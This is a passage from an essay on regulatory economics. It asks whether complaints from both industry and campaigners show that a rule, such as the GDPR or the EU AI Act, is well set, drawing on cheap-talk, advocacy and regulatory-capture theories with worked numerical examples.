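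Liberals and conservatives seem about equally prone to partisan bias. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined experiments on partisan bias in American politics and found a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. But seeing bias doesn't always lead people to act on it. Lo Iacono et al. ran two online experiments in the United States, on news about police conduct and COVID-19 rules, and found an effect on how biased the news seemed but none on whether people intended to share it.

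In regulation, misperception could make complaints weaker evidence even when the two groups almost agree. With ideal points of 50 and 80 and a best level of 65, a rule that drew complaints from both sides had a 67% chance of being calibrated. Suppose that companies perceive every rule as 15 points stricter than it is, and campaigners perceive it as 15 points weaker. Companies will then complain about any rule above 35 and campaigners about any rule below 95. Both will complain across 60 points of the scale, of which 20 are calibrated. The chance falls to 33%, and the complaints lose most of their value as evidence, even though the groups' ideal points haven't changed.

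### The people who do not speak

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups whose members each have a little at stake often fail to organise. Suppose faulty hiring software costs 500,000 job applicants €300 each, or €150 million in all. A €5 million campaign that raises the chance of a rule preventing this harm by 50 percentage points is worth €75 million to the applicants together. But an applicant who gives €50 pays for one hundred-thousandth of the campaign and raises the chance by 0.0005 points, which is worth about 0.15 cents to that applicant. Now suppose a software maker has €20 million at stake. If it spends €1 million on an equally effective campaign against the rule, it lowers the chance of the rule by 10 points and gains €2 million on average.

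Olson's argument implies that the software maker will campaign and the applicants will not, though the applicants have more to lose. Many applicants don't know that software rejected them. Campaign groups exist because foundations, trade unions and committed volunteers support some campaigning on applicants' behalf. The campaign groups decide which harms to take up and what level of regulation they consider ideal, and applicants have no vote on either.

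The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that organised pressure groups mostly represent business and the better-off. He also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins it, so the side that is losing in private has a reason to make the quarrel public. If he was right, a company that gets what it wants in meetings with officials has little need of the newspapers, but campaigners who are losing in those meetings need them. The louder public complaints could then come from the side with less influence in private. Newspaper readers could see little of the industry pressure on the GDPR that Jan Philipp Albrecht described.

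Even the groups that comment may not be independent of one another. *How the insiders win* (Bownds, 2021) summarises a study by Bertrand and colleagues of the comments that firms and non-profits send to US federal agencies about planned rules. Shortly after a firm gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the firm, and its comments were closer in content to the firm's than other non-profits' comments were. When a firm's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the firm's comments more closely. The study can't show whether the money changed anyone's opinion, since firms may choose non-profits that already agree with them. Either way, an official would be mistaken to count the non-profit as independent support for the firm.

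### Facts that a group can prove

Lawmakers still have good reasons to listen to opponents, and economists have worked out when self-interested groups will tell a decision-maker the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied groups that offer verifiable information, meaning they can hide facts but not fake them.

Suppose a company knows what share of qualified applicants its hiring software wrongly rejects. The rate is 2%, 6% or 10%, and an official considers each equally likely. The company can prove the true rate or say nothing, and it wants the official to believe the rate is low. If the official reacts to silence by assuming the average, 6%, a company with a 2% rate will prove it. A shrewd official then reasons that a silent company must have a rate of 6% or 10%, and assumes 8%. A company with a 6% rate now gains by proving it. Only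 companies with a 10% rate stay silent, so the official learns the true rate in every case without hearing from an opponent.

This reasoning works only if the official knows what the company wants and that it has the figures. A more trusting official, who goes on assuming 6% whenever nobody proves otherwise, will be wrong about every company with a 10% rate. If campaigners can also prove the rate, and want the official to believe it is high, they will reveal the 10% and the company will reveal the 2%. At 6%, the official's assumption is already correct. Whenever the official's belief is wrong, one of the two sides gains by correcting it. This is the best argument for hearing both sides, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can work this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. They also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated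 or poorly informed.

EU lawmaking on technology only partly meets these conditions. The two sides have opposing interests, and officials know roughly what each wants. But the companies hold most of the test results, and while lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, its duties to document high-risk systems did not yet apply. Campaigners can't reveal the 10% figure if they can't obtain it. Many of the disputed claims are also predictions, such as how many start-ups a rule will discourage, which neither side can prove.

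A second difficulty is that groups must spend money to find facts in the first place. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, show that opposition can weaken their reasons to do so. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some software does serious harm, and that campaigners who investigate would find proof of such harm 60% of the time. If only the campaigners investigate and they report nothing, the official should lower the chance of harm to 29%:

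0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

Reporting nothing hurts the campaigners' cause, so they have a strong reason to investigate. Now suppose the company also investigates, with a 60% chance of proving that harmless software is harmless. If neither group reports anything, the official can't tell whose evidence is missing and still puts the chance of harm at 50%. Proof of harm would then raise that estimate by 50 points, compared with 71 when only the campaigners were investigating. The campaigners therefore have less reason to investigate, and so does the company. In this model, groups that specialise in different questions investigate more than groups that argue opposite sides of the same one.

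### Advocates who have to search

In their 1999 paper *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different reason for wanting opponents. They asked why courts and other institutions rely on people who each argue one side, when a single neutral investigator could look into both.

Suppose an official can't observe how hard an investigator works and can only pay a bonus when the evidence changes a decision. A search for evidence in favour of a rule and a search for evidence against it each succeed half the time, independently of each other. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the decision doesn't change. An investigator who makes only one search earns the bonus 50% of the time. One who makes both earns it when exactly one succeeds, which is also 50% of the time (0.25 + 0.25). The second search therefore takes effort without making the bonus more likely, and an investigator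 who has already found evidence on one side would lose the bonus by finding evidence on the other.

An official can get both halves of the evidence from two advocates if each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way. When both search, each wins 25% of the time, and an advocate who stops searching never wins. Their partisanship therefore keeps both of them searching.

The model depends on both sides having a reward for winning and the means to search. Companies have the reward because a lighter rule saves them money. Job applicants would gain from a stricter one, but they don't pay the campaigners' salaries. If a well-funded industry finds existing evidence half the time and a small campaign group finds it a tenth of the time, industry alone has evidence in 45% of cases (0.5 × 0.9) and the campaigners alone in 5% (0.1 × 0.5). An official who follows the evidence will side with industry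 nine times as often, even though the two cases are equally strong. Tech Monitor reported that industry lobbyists predominated in the Commission's meetings on the Digital Services Act. This suggests that such inequality is real in Brussels, although meetings are a crude measure of the ability to find evidence.

### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what groups tell lawmakers is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't verify. In a 2001 paper, Krishna and Morgan asked what a decision-maker can learn from two experts who know the truth, have different interests and speak one after the other in public. Unlike groups that want the same rule whatever the facts, each of these experts wants a rule that depends on the facts. If a product proves more dangerous, even its makers accept a stricter rule, though never quite as strict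 as the public would want.

Their results apply to the scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that industry always wants a rule 30 points below the best level and campaigners always want one 20 points above it. An official who can consult only industry learns nothing, since industry would understate the best level whatever it was. An official who can consult only the campaigners learns at most whether the best level is above or below 10. If industry speaks first and the campaigners reply, the official can do much better by accepting industry's figure unless the campaigners name one at least 40 points higher, and accepting theirs if they do.

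Suppose the best level is 50, campaigners want 70 and industry wants 20. If industry truthfully says 50, the campaigners could force the rule up to 90, but 90 is as far from 70 as 50 is, so they gain nothing and accept. If industry says 40, the campaigners can get 80, which they much prefer to 40, so they object. Industry then gets 80 instead of 50, so it does better by telling the truth. The official learns the exact level whenever it is below 60. Above 60, the campaigners' threat doesn't work because carrying it out would need a level higher than 100, and the official learns only that the best level is between 60 and 100.

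When this arrangement works, the campaigners openly accept a figure 20 points lower than they would like. Loud objections from both sides would suggest that it had broken down. The result also fails completely if both groups are extremists, who on this scale want a level 50 points or more from the best one. Krishna and Morgan call this the "Crossfire Effect", after an American television programme that set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger every week. Some groups that lobby on AI would ask for the same thing whatever the facts were, so an official can't learn the facts from them, however many there are.

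Krishna and Morgan also found that when two experts are biased in the same direction, the official does best by consulting only the less biased one. Ten trade associations that want weaker rules may therefore be no more informative than the most moderate of them alone.

The assumptions are demanding. Both groups must know the truth, everyone must know how far each group's wishes differ from the public's, and each side must hear what the other has said. Hidden funding of the kind Bertrand and colleagues studied makes it harder to know how a group's wishes differ from the public's, and trilogues and closed Council meetings make it harder for each side to hear the other. When France and Germany resisted the rules for general-purpose models, campaigners could respond only to what leaked to the press from the meetings.

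In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999, final version 2002) reached a more hopeful result by dropping the assumption that policy varies along a single scale. Suppose an AI law has one article on hiring software and another on police cameras. Software makers want the first to be too loose and police forces want the second to be too loose, but each group wants what the public wants on the other article. A lawmaker can then believe the software makers only about cameras and the police only about hiring software. Neither group gains by lying, because a lie would only produce an article that it also thinks is wrong. Both therefore tell the truth, however extreme their wishes are on their own subject.

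Groups rarely divide so neatly, but Battaglini proved that the method works more generally. Suppose software makers want the hiring article 40 points looser and the camera article 10 points looser than in the best law. Starting from the best law, they would be worse off if the hiring article got 1 point looser for every 4 points the camera article got stricter, and also if the reverse happened. The lawmaker can therefore trust them about where the best law lies along that line, and use another group to settle the rest. The method fails when both groups' wishes lie on a single line through the best law, for instance when campaigners want both articles stricter in the same proportions as the companies want them looser. The balance argument describes this kind of dispute.

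A law with a hundred articles covers many subjects, so the EU probably meets this condition better than the others. It is harder to meet the requirement that every group know the facts even on subjects where it has no stake. Software makers, for example, may know very little about police cameras. Battaglini's own example is the 1977 debate on the US Clean Air Act, in which environmentalists supplied evidence on health, the car industry supplied evidence on jobs, and each almost ignored the other's subject. Congress learned a good deal from this, but the car industry spoke about jobs because it hoped to win on that subject, so the debate was at least as much a case of Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates as of disinterested experts.

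### Complaints as fire alarms

Complaints can also help lawmakers after a law is in force. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines samples of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to see what an agency does, object and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone objects. Fire alarms take Congress much less work, and McCubbins and Schwartz argue that a Congress that runs few patrols may still be supervising its agencies well.

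A group's objection is evidence that a decision is unlawful only if the group objects more often to unlawful decisions than to lawful ones. Suppose that one in ten of an agency's decisions breaks the law. One group objects to 95% of the unlawful decisions and 90% of the lawful ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so its objection raises the chance that a decision is unlawful from 10% to about 10.5%. Another group, which has few lawyers and chooses its cases carefully, objects to 60% of the unlawful decisions and 5% of the lawful ones. Its likelihood ratio is 12, so its objection raises the chance from 10% to 57%. Legislators should look first at the second group's objections, even though the first group objects far more often.

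Oversight that relies on complaints also needs people close enough to a problem to notice it and legislators who respond. Olson's silent applicants illustrate the first difficulty. On the second, Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists know much less about when individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that let them do so. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observe in *Learning from Oversight* that some scholars have assumed that oversight is enough to solve the problems of delegation. As the title suggests, legislators must also learn something from it.

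The GDPR has an alarm of this kind, since people can complain to a national authority and privacy groups can do it for them. Such a complaint names a company and what it did with someone's data, so the authority can investigate, and it is evidence about whether the company obeyed the rule. A statement to the press that the GDPR is too weak gives the authority nothing to investigate, so McCubbins and Schwartz's argument doesn't apply to it.

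### When rival claims reveal the truth

Suppose a company says that documenting its hiring software will cost €300,000, and a campaign group says €30,000. An official who splits the difference gets €165,000, but one who asks both sides for a breakdown learns that the company included €200,000 for tests it already carries out for its customers, and that the campaigners left out €70,000 in legal fees. Both corrected figures are €100,000. RNZ quotes old advice to journalists that when one person says it is raining and another says it isn't, they should look out of the window.

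The official could do this because the costs appear in invoices, each side had the motive and means to find the other's mistake, and someone in the office had time to read the answers. If the company may keep its breakdown confidential, the campaigners can't point out the €200,000. If they have no accountant, they won't find it even in a published breakdown. And if the official records only that industry calls the duty too expensive and campaigners call it too weak, the details never come up. The two groups would probably have made those complaints whether the true cost was €10,000 or €1 million.

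## What theories of regulatory capture predict about opposition

An official who checks both sides' cost figures wants to get the rule right. Other officials may want votes, campaign money or a later job in the industry, and since the 1970s economists have built theories of regulation around such motives. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Most theories of capture imply that companies will complain even about a rule they have captured, so loud complaints from industry don't show that a rule is free of capture.

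### Industries that want regulation

Until about 1960, most economists assumed that regulators kept down the prices of monopolies such as electricity companies. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared American states that regulated electricity prices with states that did not, and found a difference of less than 5%. The result was partly a mistake. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they had miscoded a variable, and that the corrected figures put prices about a quarter lower in the regulated states, though the estimate is imprecise. By then their study had prompted economists to examine many other industries. In transport, where firms would otherwise have competed, researchers typically found that regulation raised prices.

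Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or enforce a minimum price. When he wrote, for example, the American aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

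Consumers rarely stop rules that benefit an industry at their expense, because each loses too little to make learning about the rule worthwhile and because, as Olson described, they are hard to organise. Stigler's theory therefore predicts little complaint from the people who pay. It also allows for complaints from organised opponents and from within the industry. When Stigler compared truck weight limits across the states, he found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, since farmers could resist the railways. Political influence also divides benefits within an industry differently from a cartel. Under the American quotas on imported oil, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil consumption and the largest only 3.8%. The largest refiners thus had a reason to object to a scheme that benefited their industry.

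Later work weakened the claim that industries acquire regulation. Peltzman wrote in ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that industries have often, and perhaps mainly, resisted new regulation. American companies fought consumer laws before the First World War, labour laws in the 1930s, and environmental and safety laws in the 1970s. But once a law exists, the industry usually has a large say in how the agency applies it. Companies can therefore sincerely oppose a law, lose, and later capture the regulator, so their complaints before a vote are poor evidence about whether capture will follow.

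### A regulator who balances two sides

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, worked out what a self-interested regulator does when both sides can offer something. The regulator sets a price and wants as much political support as possible. Support M depends on the price p and on the industry's profit π. It falls when the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because companies reward the regulator with votes and money. Profit in turn depends on the price, π = f(p). The regulator does best at the price where

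M_π = −M_p / f_p

M_π is the support gained from one more euro of profit. When the price rises by one euro, f_p is the change in profit, and M_p is the change in support if profit stays the same. The right-hand side is therefore the support gained from a price cut that costs the industry one euro of profit. If the left-hand side were larger, the regulator would gain support by raising the price, and if it were smaller, by cutting it.

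Consumers object to price rises and companies reward profit, so both sides of the equation are positive. This means f_p must also be positive, so a higher price would still increase profit. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly price, which maximizes the industry's profit, unless consumers don't react to price at all. Even an industry with great influence over its regulator has a reason to ask for a higher price.

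Suppose consumers buy 10 − p units of a product at a price of €p, and each unit costs €2 to supply. The efficient price is €2, because everyone willing to pay the cost of a unit then gets one. The monopoly price is €6. Profit is (p − 2)(10 − p), and consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, is (10 − p)²/2. Suppose also that a euro of profit brings the regulator 0.6 units of support and a euro of consumer surplus brings 0.4. These constant weights are simpler than Peltzman's general function, but the regulator reasons the same way.

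| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Profit plus consumer surplus | Regulator's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 12.8 |
| €3 | 7 | 24.5 | 31.5 | 14.0 |
| €4 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 14.4 |
| €5 | 15 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| €6 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 12.8 |

The regulator chooses €4. At that price, a small increase would gain support from the industry at a rate of 0.6 × (12 − 2p) = 2.4 per euro and lose support from consumers at the same rate, 0.4 × (10 − p) = 2.4. The industry calls the price too low, consumers call it too high, and they push equally hard. The price is exactly midway between the efficient price and the monopoly price. By the balance argument, this price would be well set, but the industry is making three quarters of the monopoly profit, and €2 of surplus is lost.

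Equal pressure isn't special to that price. It is how the regulator decides where to stop, so it appears whatever the weights are.

| Weight on profit | Weight on consumer surplus | Price chosen | Pressure from industry | Pressure from consumers | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | €2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | €4.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | €4.91 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 4.23 |
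| 0.8 | 0.2 | €5.43 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 5.88 |

The pressures are equal in the top row, where the price is right, and in the bottom row, where it is almost at the monopoly level. If regulators behave as Peltzman supposed, balanced pressure is equally likely whether or not the price is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Pressure is also weakest in the bottom row, where the regulator favours industry most. That pattern depends on the particular numbers, but it shows that weak complaints from both sides can be a worse sign than strong ones.

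Both sides can also have more to complain about without any change in the regulator's priorities. Suppose the cost of a unit rises from €2 to €3. With the original weights, the regulator raises the price from €4 to €4.75, so each side bears part of the increase. Profit falls from €12 to €9.19 and consumer surplus from €18 to €13.78. Both groups are worse off, even though the price is now €1.75 above the efficient level instead of €2. Peltzman predicts more generally that regulators share out gains and losses in this way, so customers bear part of an industry's losses and receive part of its gains.

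### The case for letting pressure groups compete

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, was more optimistic. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that deadweight cost, the part of one group's loss that no other group receives, discourages political pressure from the groups that gain from a policy and encourages it from the groups that lose.

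For the same product, a tiny increase from a price of €2 gives the industry a euro for every euro that consumers lose. At €3 consumers lose €1.17 for each extra euro of profit, at €4 they lose €1.50, and at €5 they lose €2.50. As the price rises, consumers have more to gain from resisting a further increase, relative to what the industry would gain from it. The regulator in the first table counts a euro of profit as 1.5 times a euro of consumer surplus (0.6/0.4), so it stops at €4, above which consumers lose more than €1.50 for each euro the industry gains. Waste therefore limits how high the price goes for a favoured industry, but still leaves it at twice the cost.

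*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) tested the prediction in a simulated farm economy based on Becker's theory. When farmers could expand production more easily, a given subsidy drew more resources into farming and wasted more. The amount farmers received fell from $49.98 to $39.20, as Becker's theory predicts.

Becker's theory also supports the bolder claim that competition between groups will tend to produce efficient policies. Bullock and Salhofer (1995), in *Is government efficient?*, explain that if some change would make one group better off and no group worse off, somebody would campaign for it, nobody would oppose it, and the government would adopt it. Any policy that lasts should therefore be impossible to improve without hurting some group. In the example, lawmakers could set the price at €2 and have consumers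 pay the industry €13 through a tax. The industry would have €13 instead of €12 and consumers €19 instead of €18, so both should prefer this policy.

Stigler had already explained why an industry might refuse to trade a protective rule for cash. The American oil quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and he estimated that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business, whereas the quotas kept the benefit for existing companies. The taxes needed to fund a subsidy also create waste, which may use up the saving. An efficient deal is likely only if lawmakers can offer the industry something as secure as the inefficient rule.

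The people who pay must also be able to resist. The law professor Elhauge (1991) points out in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* that older theories of pluralism took the money and effort a group spends on politics as a fair measure of how much its members care. If that were so, balanced pressure would mean balanced interests, which would give the balance argument some support. But Olson's argument implies that large groups with small individual stakes spend far too little for this measure to be fair. If that makes a euro lost by consumers count only a quarter as much as a euro gained by the industry, the regulator in the example will raise the price to €5.43 before consumers' resistance stops the increase.

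In Becker's model, groups also respond to pressure from their opponents, but real groups may not. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* examines pressure over which species the United States should add to its endangered list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but Ando found no evidence that pressure from one group changes how much another applies. If consumers don't step up their efforts when an industry does, competition between them is a weaker safeguard against capture.

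Competing for influence is expensive. In Bullock's baseline simulation, a subsidy gives farmers about $35 and costs consumers and taxpayers about $42, so roughly $7 is wasted. The farmers spend $50 on politics, and consumers and taxpayers spend $41 opposing them. Both groups end up worse off than they would be with no subsidy and no lobbying, but each would do worse still by stopping alone. Strong, evenly matched opposition may therefore be a sign that both groups are wasting money.

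Becker's claim is also hard to test. Bullock and Salhofer describe a 1993 study by Gisser, which found that American farm policy, which combined guaranteed prices with limits on planted land, was more efficient than guaranteed prices alone. They object that a policy can beat one alternative and still be worse than many others. To confirm Becker's claim, a researcher would have to show that no available policy is better for everyone.

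Peltzman's own experience suggests that waste eventually provokes reform, but slowly. In 1971 he was on the staff of the White House's economic advisers, who wanted to let American railways and trucking companies compete on price. The truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the old system, while the railways and shippers, who stood to gain from the change, hardly lobbied at all. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the officials that members of Congress were frightened of the truckers, and the plan died. In 1975, as president, Ford told his advisers to make the same reform their highest priority, and within five years Congress had passed everything on the 1971 list. Inflation had made lower prices politically attractive, and the government was paying billions to keep bankrupt railways running.

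Complaints about the reform in 1971 came almost entirely from the side defending the worse policy. An observer who required complaints from both sides before trusting a reform would have rejected it.

### Why companies complain about rules that favour them

Companies in the same industry often want different rules. Suppose a new law requires every maker of hiring software to spend €600,000 a year on documentation. This costs €6 per licence for a market leader that sells 100,000 licences a year, but €150 for a small rival that sells 4,000. If several rivals leave the market and the leader can then charge €10 more per licence, its revenue rises by €1 million, so it gains €400,000 a year even though the rule raises its costs.

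The market leader still has reasons to complain. It wants the documentation to cost it less while remaining too expensive for small firms, and it won't want to say in public that the law protects it from competition. Small firms complain because the law may close them down, and a trade association that represents all of these companies can sincerely call the law too strict. If the documents do little for job applicants, campaigners will call it too weak. Both sides are then right, even though the law benefits one of the companies that complained. Finding out whether the GDPR had this effect requires evidence on which companies lost customers after 2018.

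In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how rules that benefit particular businesses can win respectable support. Laws that stop shops selling alcohol on Sundays please Baptists, who object to drinking, and also bootleggers, who sell it illegally and lose their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a moral reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers don't have to say anything in public. The two groups needn't meet or even know of each other. Someone reading a newspaper report about the law would see religious supporters and commercial opponents, but not the bootleggers, who profit most from it.

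American rules on coal-fired power stations followed a similar pattern. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, the Environmental Protection Agency required new ones to remove most of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Electricity companies argued in court that the standard was too strict, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued in the same case that it was too lax. The judges upheld the standard in 1981.

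In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the requirement mainly benefited producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who had supported it alongside environmentalists. Without it, power companies could have met a limit on emissions by buying cleaner coal from the west, often at lower cost. Ackerman and Hassler also warned that the cost of new power stations would keep dirtier old ones running for longer. If they were right, both sides complained about a rule that cost more and left the air dirtier than an available alternative would have.

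Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) traced capture to information that the regulator has and the legislature lacks. Their model has a legislature, an agency that sometimes discovers a company's true costs, and a company that may reward the agency for keeping them secret. In a simple version with the same product as before, the company's cost is either €2 or €4 a unit, and legislators don't know which. If the agency reports that the cost is €2, legislators cap the price at €2 and the company makes no profit. If the agency reports that it learned nothing, they cap the price at €4, because a company with the higher cost would otherwise close. A company with the lower cost then makes €12, so it would pay up to €12 for the agency's silence.

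Suppose a captured regulator caps a company's price at €4 when its true cost, which is kept secret, is €2. Consumer groups will complain that €4 is too high, but they can't prove it. The company will complain that €4 barely covers its costs, as a company with a true cost of €4 would, because admitting otherwise would reveal the secret. The public hears the same complaints whether the cap equals the true cost or is double it, so the company's complaint helps the capture continue.

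Laffont and Tirole concluded that legislators should make it less valuable for a company to keep its costs secret, for instance by choosing rules under which a low-cost company gains less from passing for a high-cost one. Such rules may weaken companies' incentive to cut their costs. Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when legislators know less about the industry than the agency does. A complaint from such an industry deserves less trust than the same complaint from one whose costs anyone can look up.

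### How much proof a charge of capture needs

If industry complaints don't disprove capture, a critic could see capture everywhere, treating a company's support for a rule as proof that it wrote the rule and its opposition as an attempt to hide that. The company's position would then be no evidence of capture, because the critic would reach the same conclusion either way.

Elhauge pointed out that nobody can say an interest group has too much influence without some view of what policy would be right, because a group's influence on a law doesn't by itself show that the law is bad. In the price example, we can recognize capture only because we know the efficient price is €2.

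In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture, and neither a company's satisfaction nor its anger meets it. Anyone who alleges capture must first describe the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

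Colorado's AI law is a promising but unproven example of regulatory capture. Robert Rodriguez blamed industry spending for the end of the stricter version, which is good evidence of what the industry did and wanted. But proving capture would also require showing that the original impact assessments protected people at a reasonable cost. If they mostly produced paperwork, the companies' lobbying may have improved the law.

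Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, which leaves it worse off. The price of €4 could result from either. If the industry would otherwise be a monopoly charging €6, regulation has helped consumers, though less than it should have. If companies would otherwise compete and sell at €2, regulation has doubled the price. Consumers call €4 too high in both cases, so their complaint doesn't show whether they need a better regulator or no regulator.

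In Stigler's examples, companies wanted rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter uses the term corrosive capture for the opposite strategy, in which companies weaken the rules that bind them by getting deadlines postponed, exemptions added or inspections cut. Companies pursuing that strategy will say that the rule is too strict, and so will companies that face a bad rule. Readers can't tell the two apart from the complaint alone, although a record of what the companies asked for and received might help.

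Chomanski and Lauwaert (2024) use a lower standard in *Digital privacy and the law*, calling policy captured, roughly, when it responds more to special interests than to ordinary voters. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who argues that voters can't hold politicians to account on subjects they don't understand. They also draw on the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who describes the "quiet politics" of issues that few voters follow. On such issues, companies' expertise and lobbying count for more, because journalists have little reason to report on them and ambitious politicians have little to gain by learning about them.

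Digital policy seems to fit these theories. In a 2021 EU survey that Chomanski and Lauwaert cite, 1% of respondents picked digitalisation as the first priority for the European Parliament, the lowest share of the 15 topics. Another study found that people would share their bank balance with a company in exchange for an average of about $8.50 a month. Chomanski and Lauwaert conclude that privacy law is at particular risk of capture, though they describe their evidence as indirect. Their main case is the GDPR.

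Their definition omits a condition that Carpenter and Moss set, that the policy goes against the public interest. A policy can serve the public's interests without following its wishes, as many technical safety standards do on subjects where the public has hardly any. But the argument behind their definition implies that the risk of capture should be highest on subjects that few people complain about, and that a public quarrel should reduce the risk by giving journalists and politicians a reason to pay attention. Campaigners' complaints can therefore improve a rule even while the campaigners still call it too weak.

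### Claims that companies have captured AI policy

Capture is easier in AI because the technology changes rapidly, companies know much more than officials, and resources are concentrated in a few firms (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The paper adds that officials who know the limits of their knowledge turn for advice to the companies, which have a stake in the answer. This resembles the situation Laffont and Tirole modelled, except that here the officials may be as poorly informed as the legislators.

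People disagree about what AI companies would use their influence for. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and critics replied that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of this, arguing that technology companies in recent decades have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. It describes a wider range of threats from outside the industry. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies may lose business to AI, and each could press a central regulator to restrict it.

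Pressure from those groups wouldn't count as capture under the usual definition, because they aren't the regulated industry. Peltzman's model doesn't distinguish between the two, since the regulator responds to anyone who can supply support. An AI company that complains about a rule might therefore be objecting to protection that another industry obtained for itself, as the margarine makers in Stigler's account could have complained about the butter producers.

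Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were seeking them, and how. The experts worried mostly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. These concerns are closer to Carpenter's corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers against competitors.

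| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda for what officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures count interviews, so they show which channels experts think of, not how often companies use them or how well they work. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and asking them about capture prompts them to talk about it. The study is more useful as a guide to where researchers should look. Several of the channels, including agenda-setting and academic funding, operate before a draft rule exists. An influential company could therefore complain about a proposal whose scope it had already narrowed, and commentators who compared its objections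 with the campaigners' would miss that earlier influence.

In a larger 2026 study, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin, TU Delft and Carnegie Mellon University analysed 100 news stories about four events between 2023 and 2025. These were the trilogues on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers looked for 27 established patterns of what they call corporate capture and found 249 cases that fitted one of them.

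One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", in which companies try to influence officials' positions or decisions through the way they describe an issue. They usually argued that regulation stifles innovation or that a rule was red tape. Another common pattern was "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Other patterns included lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and critics, political donations, and former policymakers going to work for AI companies.

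A news story can record that a company tried to influence officials without showing that it succeeded, and the researchers say that they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Their sample is also limited to what reporters could see. Journalists learn of public statements more easily than private meetings, so the high count for narratives may partly reflect how visible they are. Companies and their critics are also likely to speak most during high-profile events, so the four events studied are a poor guide to how often capture happens in ordinary years.

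When a company says that a rule will stifle innovation, the study's researchers can count the statement as narrative capture, while a commentator who uses the balance argument can cite it as a sign that lawmakers resisted the industry. The statement alone doesn't establish either reading. The rule may stifle innovation, in which case the company is giving lawmakers useful information, or the company may be exaggerating and lawmakers may have ignored it. To learn whether the complaint had any effect, a researcher has to compare what the company asked for with the rule's text before and after the request.

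## Measuring how far lobbying changes EU rules

To estimate how far lobbying changed a rule, researchers need a record of what a group asked for, the final rule, and a baseline, which is the rule they assume would otherwise have applied. They can then calculate preference attainment, which measures how close the final text is to what the group wanted. Researchers who have done this for EU rules disagree about whether business usually wins, partly because they chose different baselines.

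### Comparing requests with results

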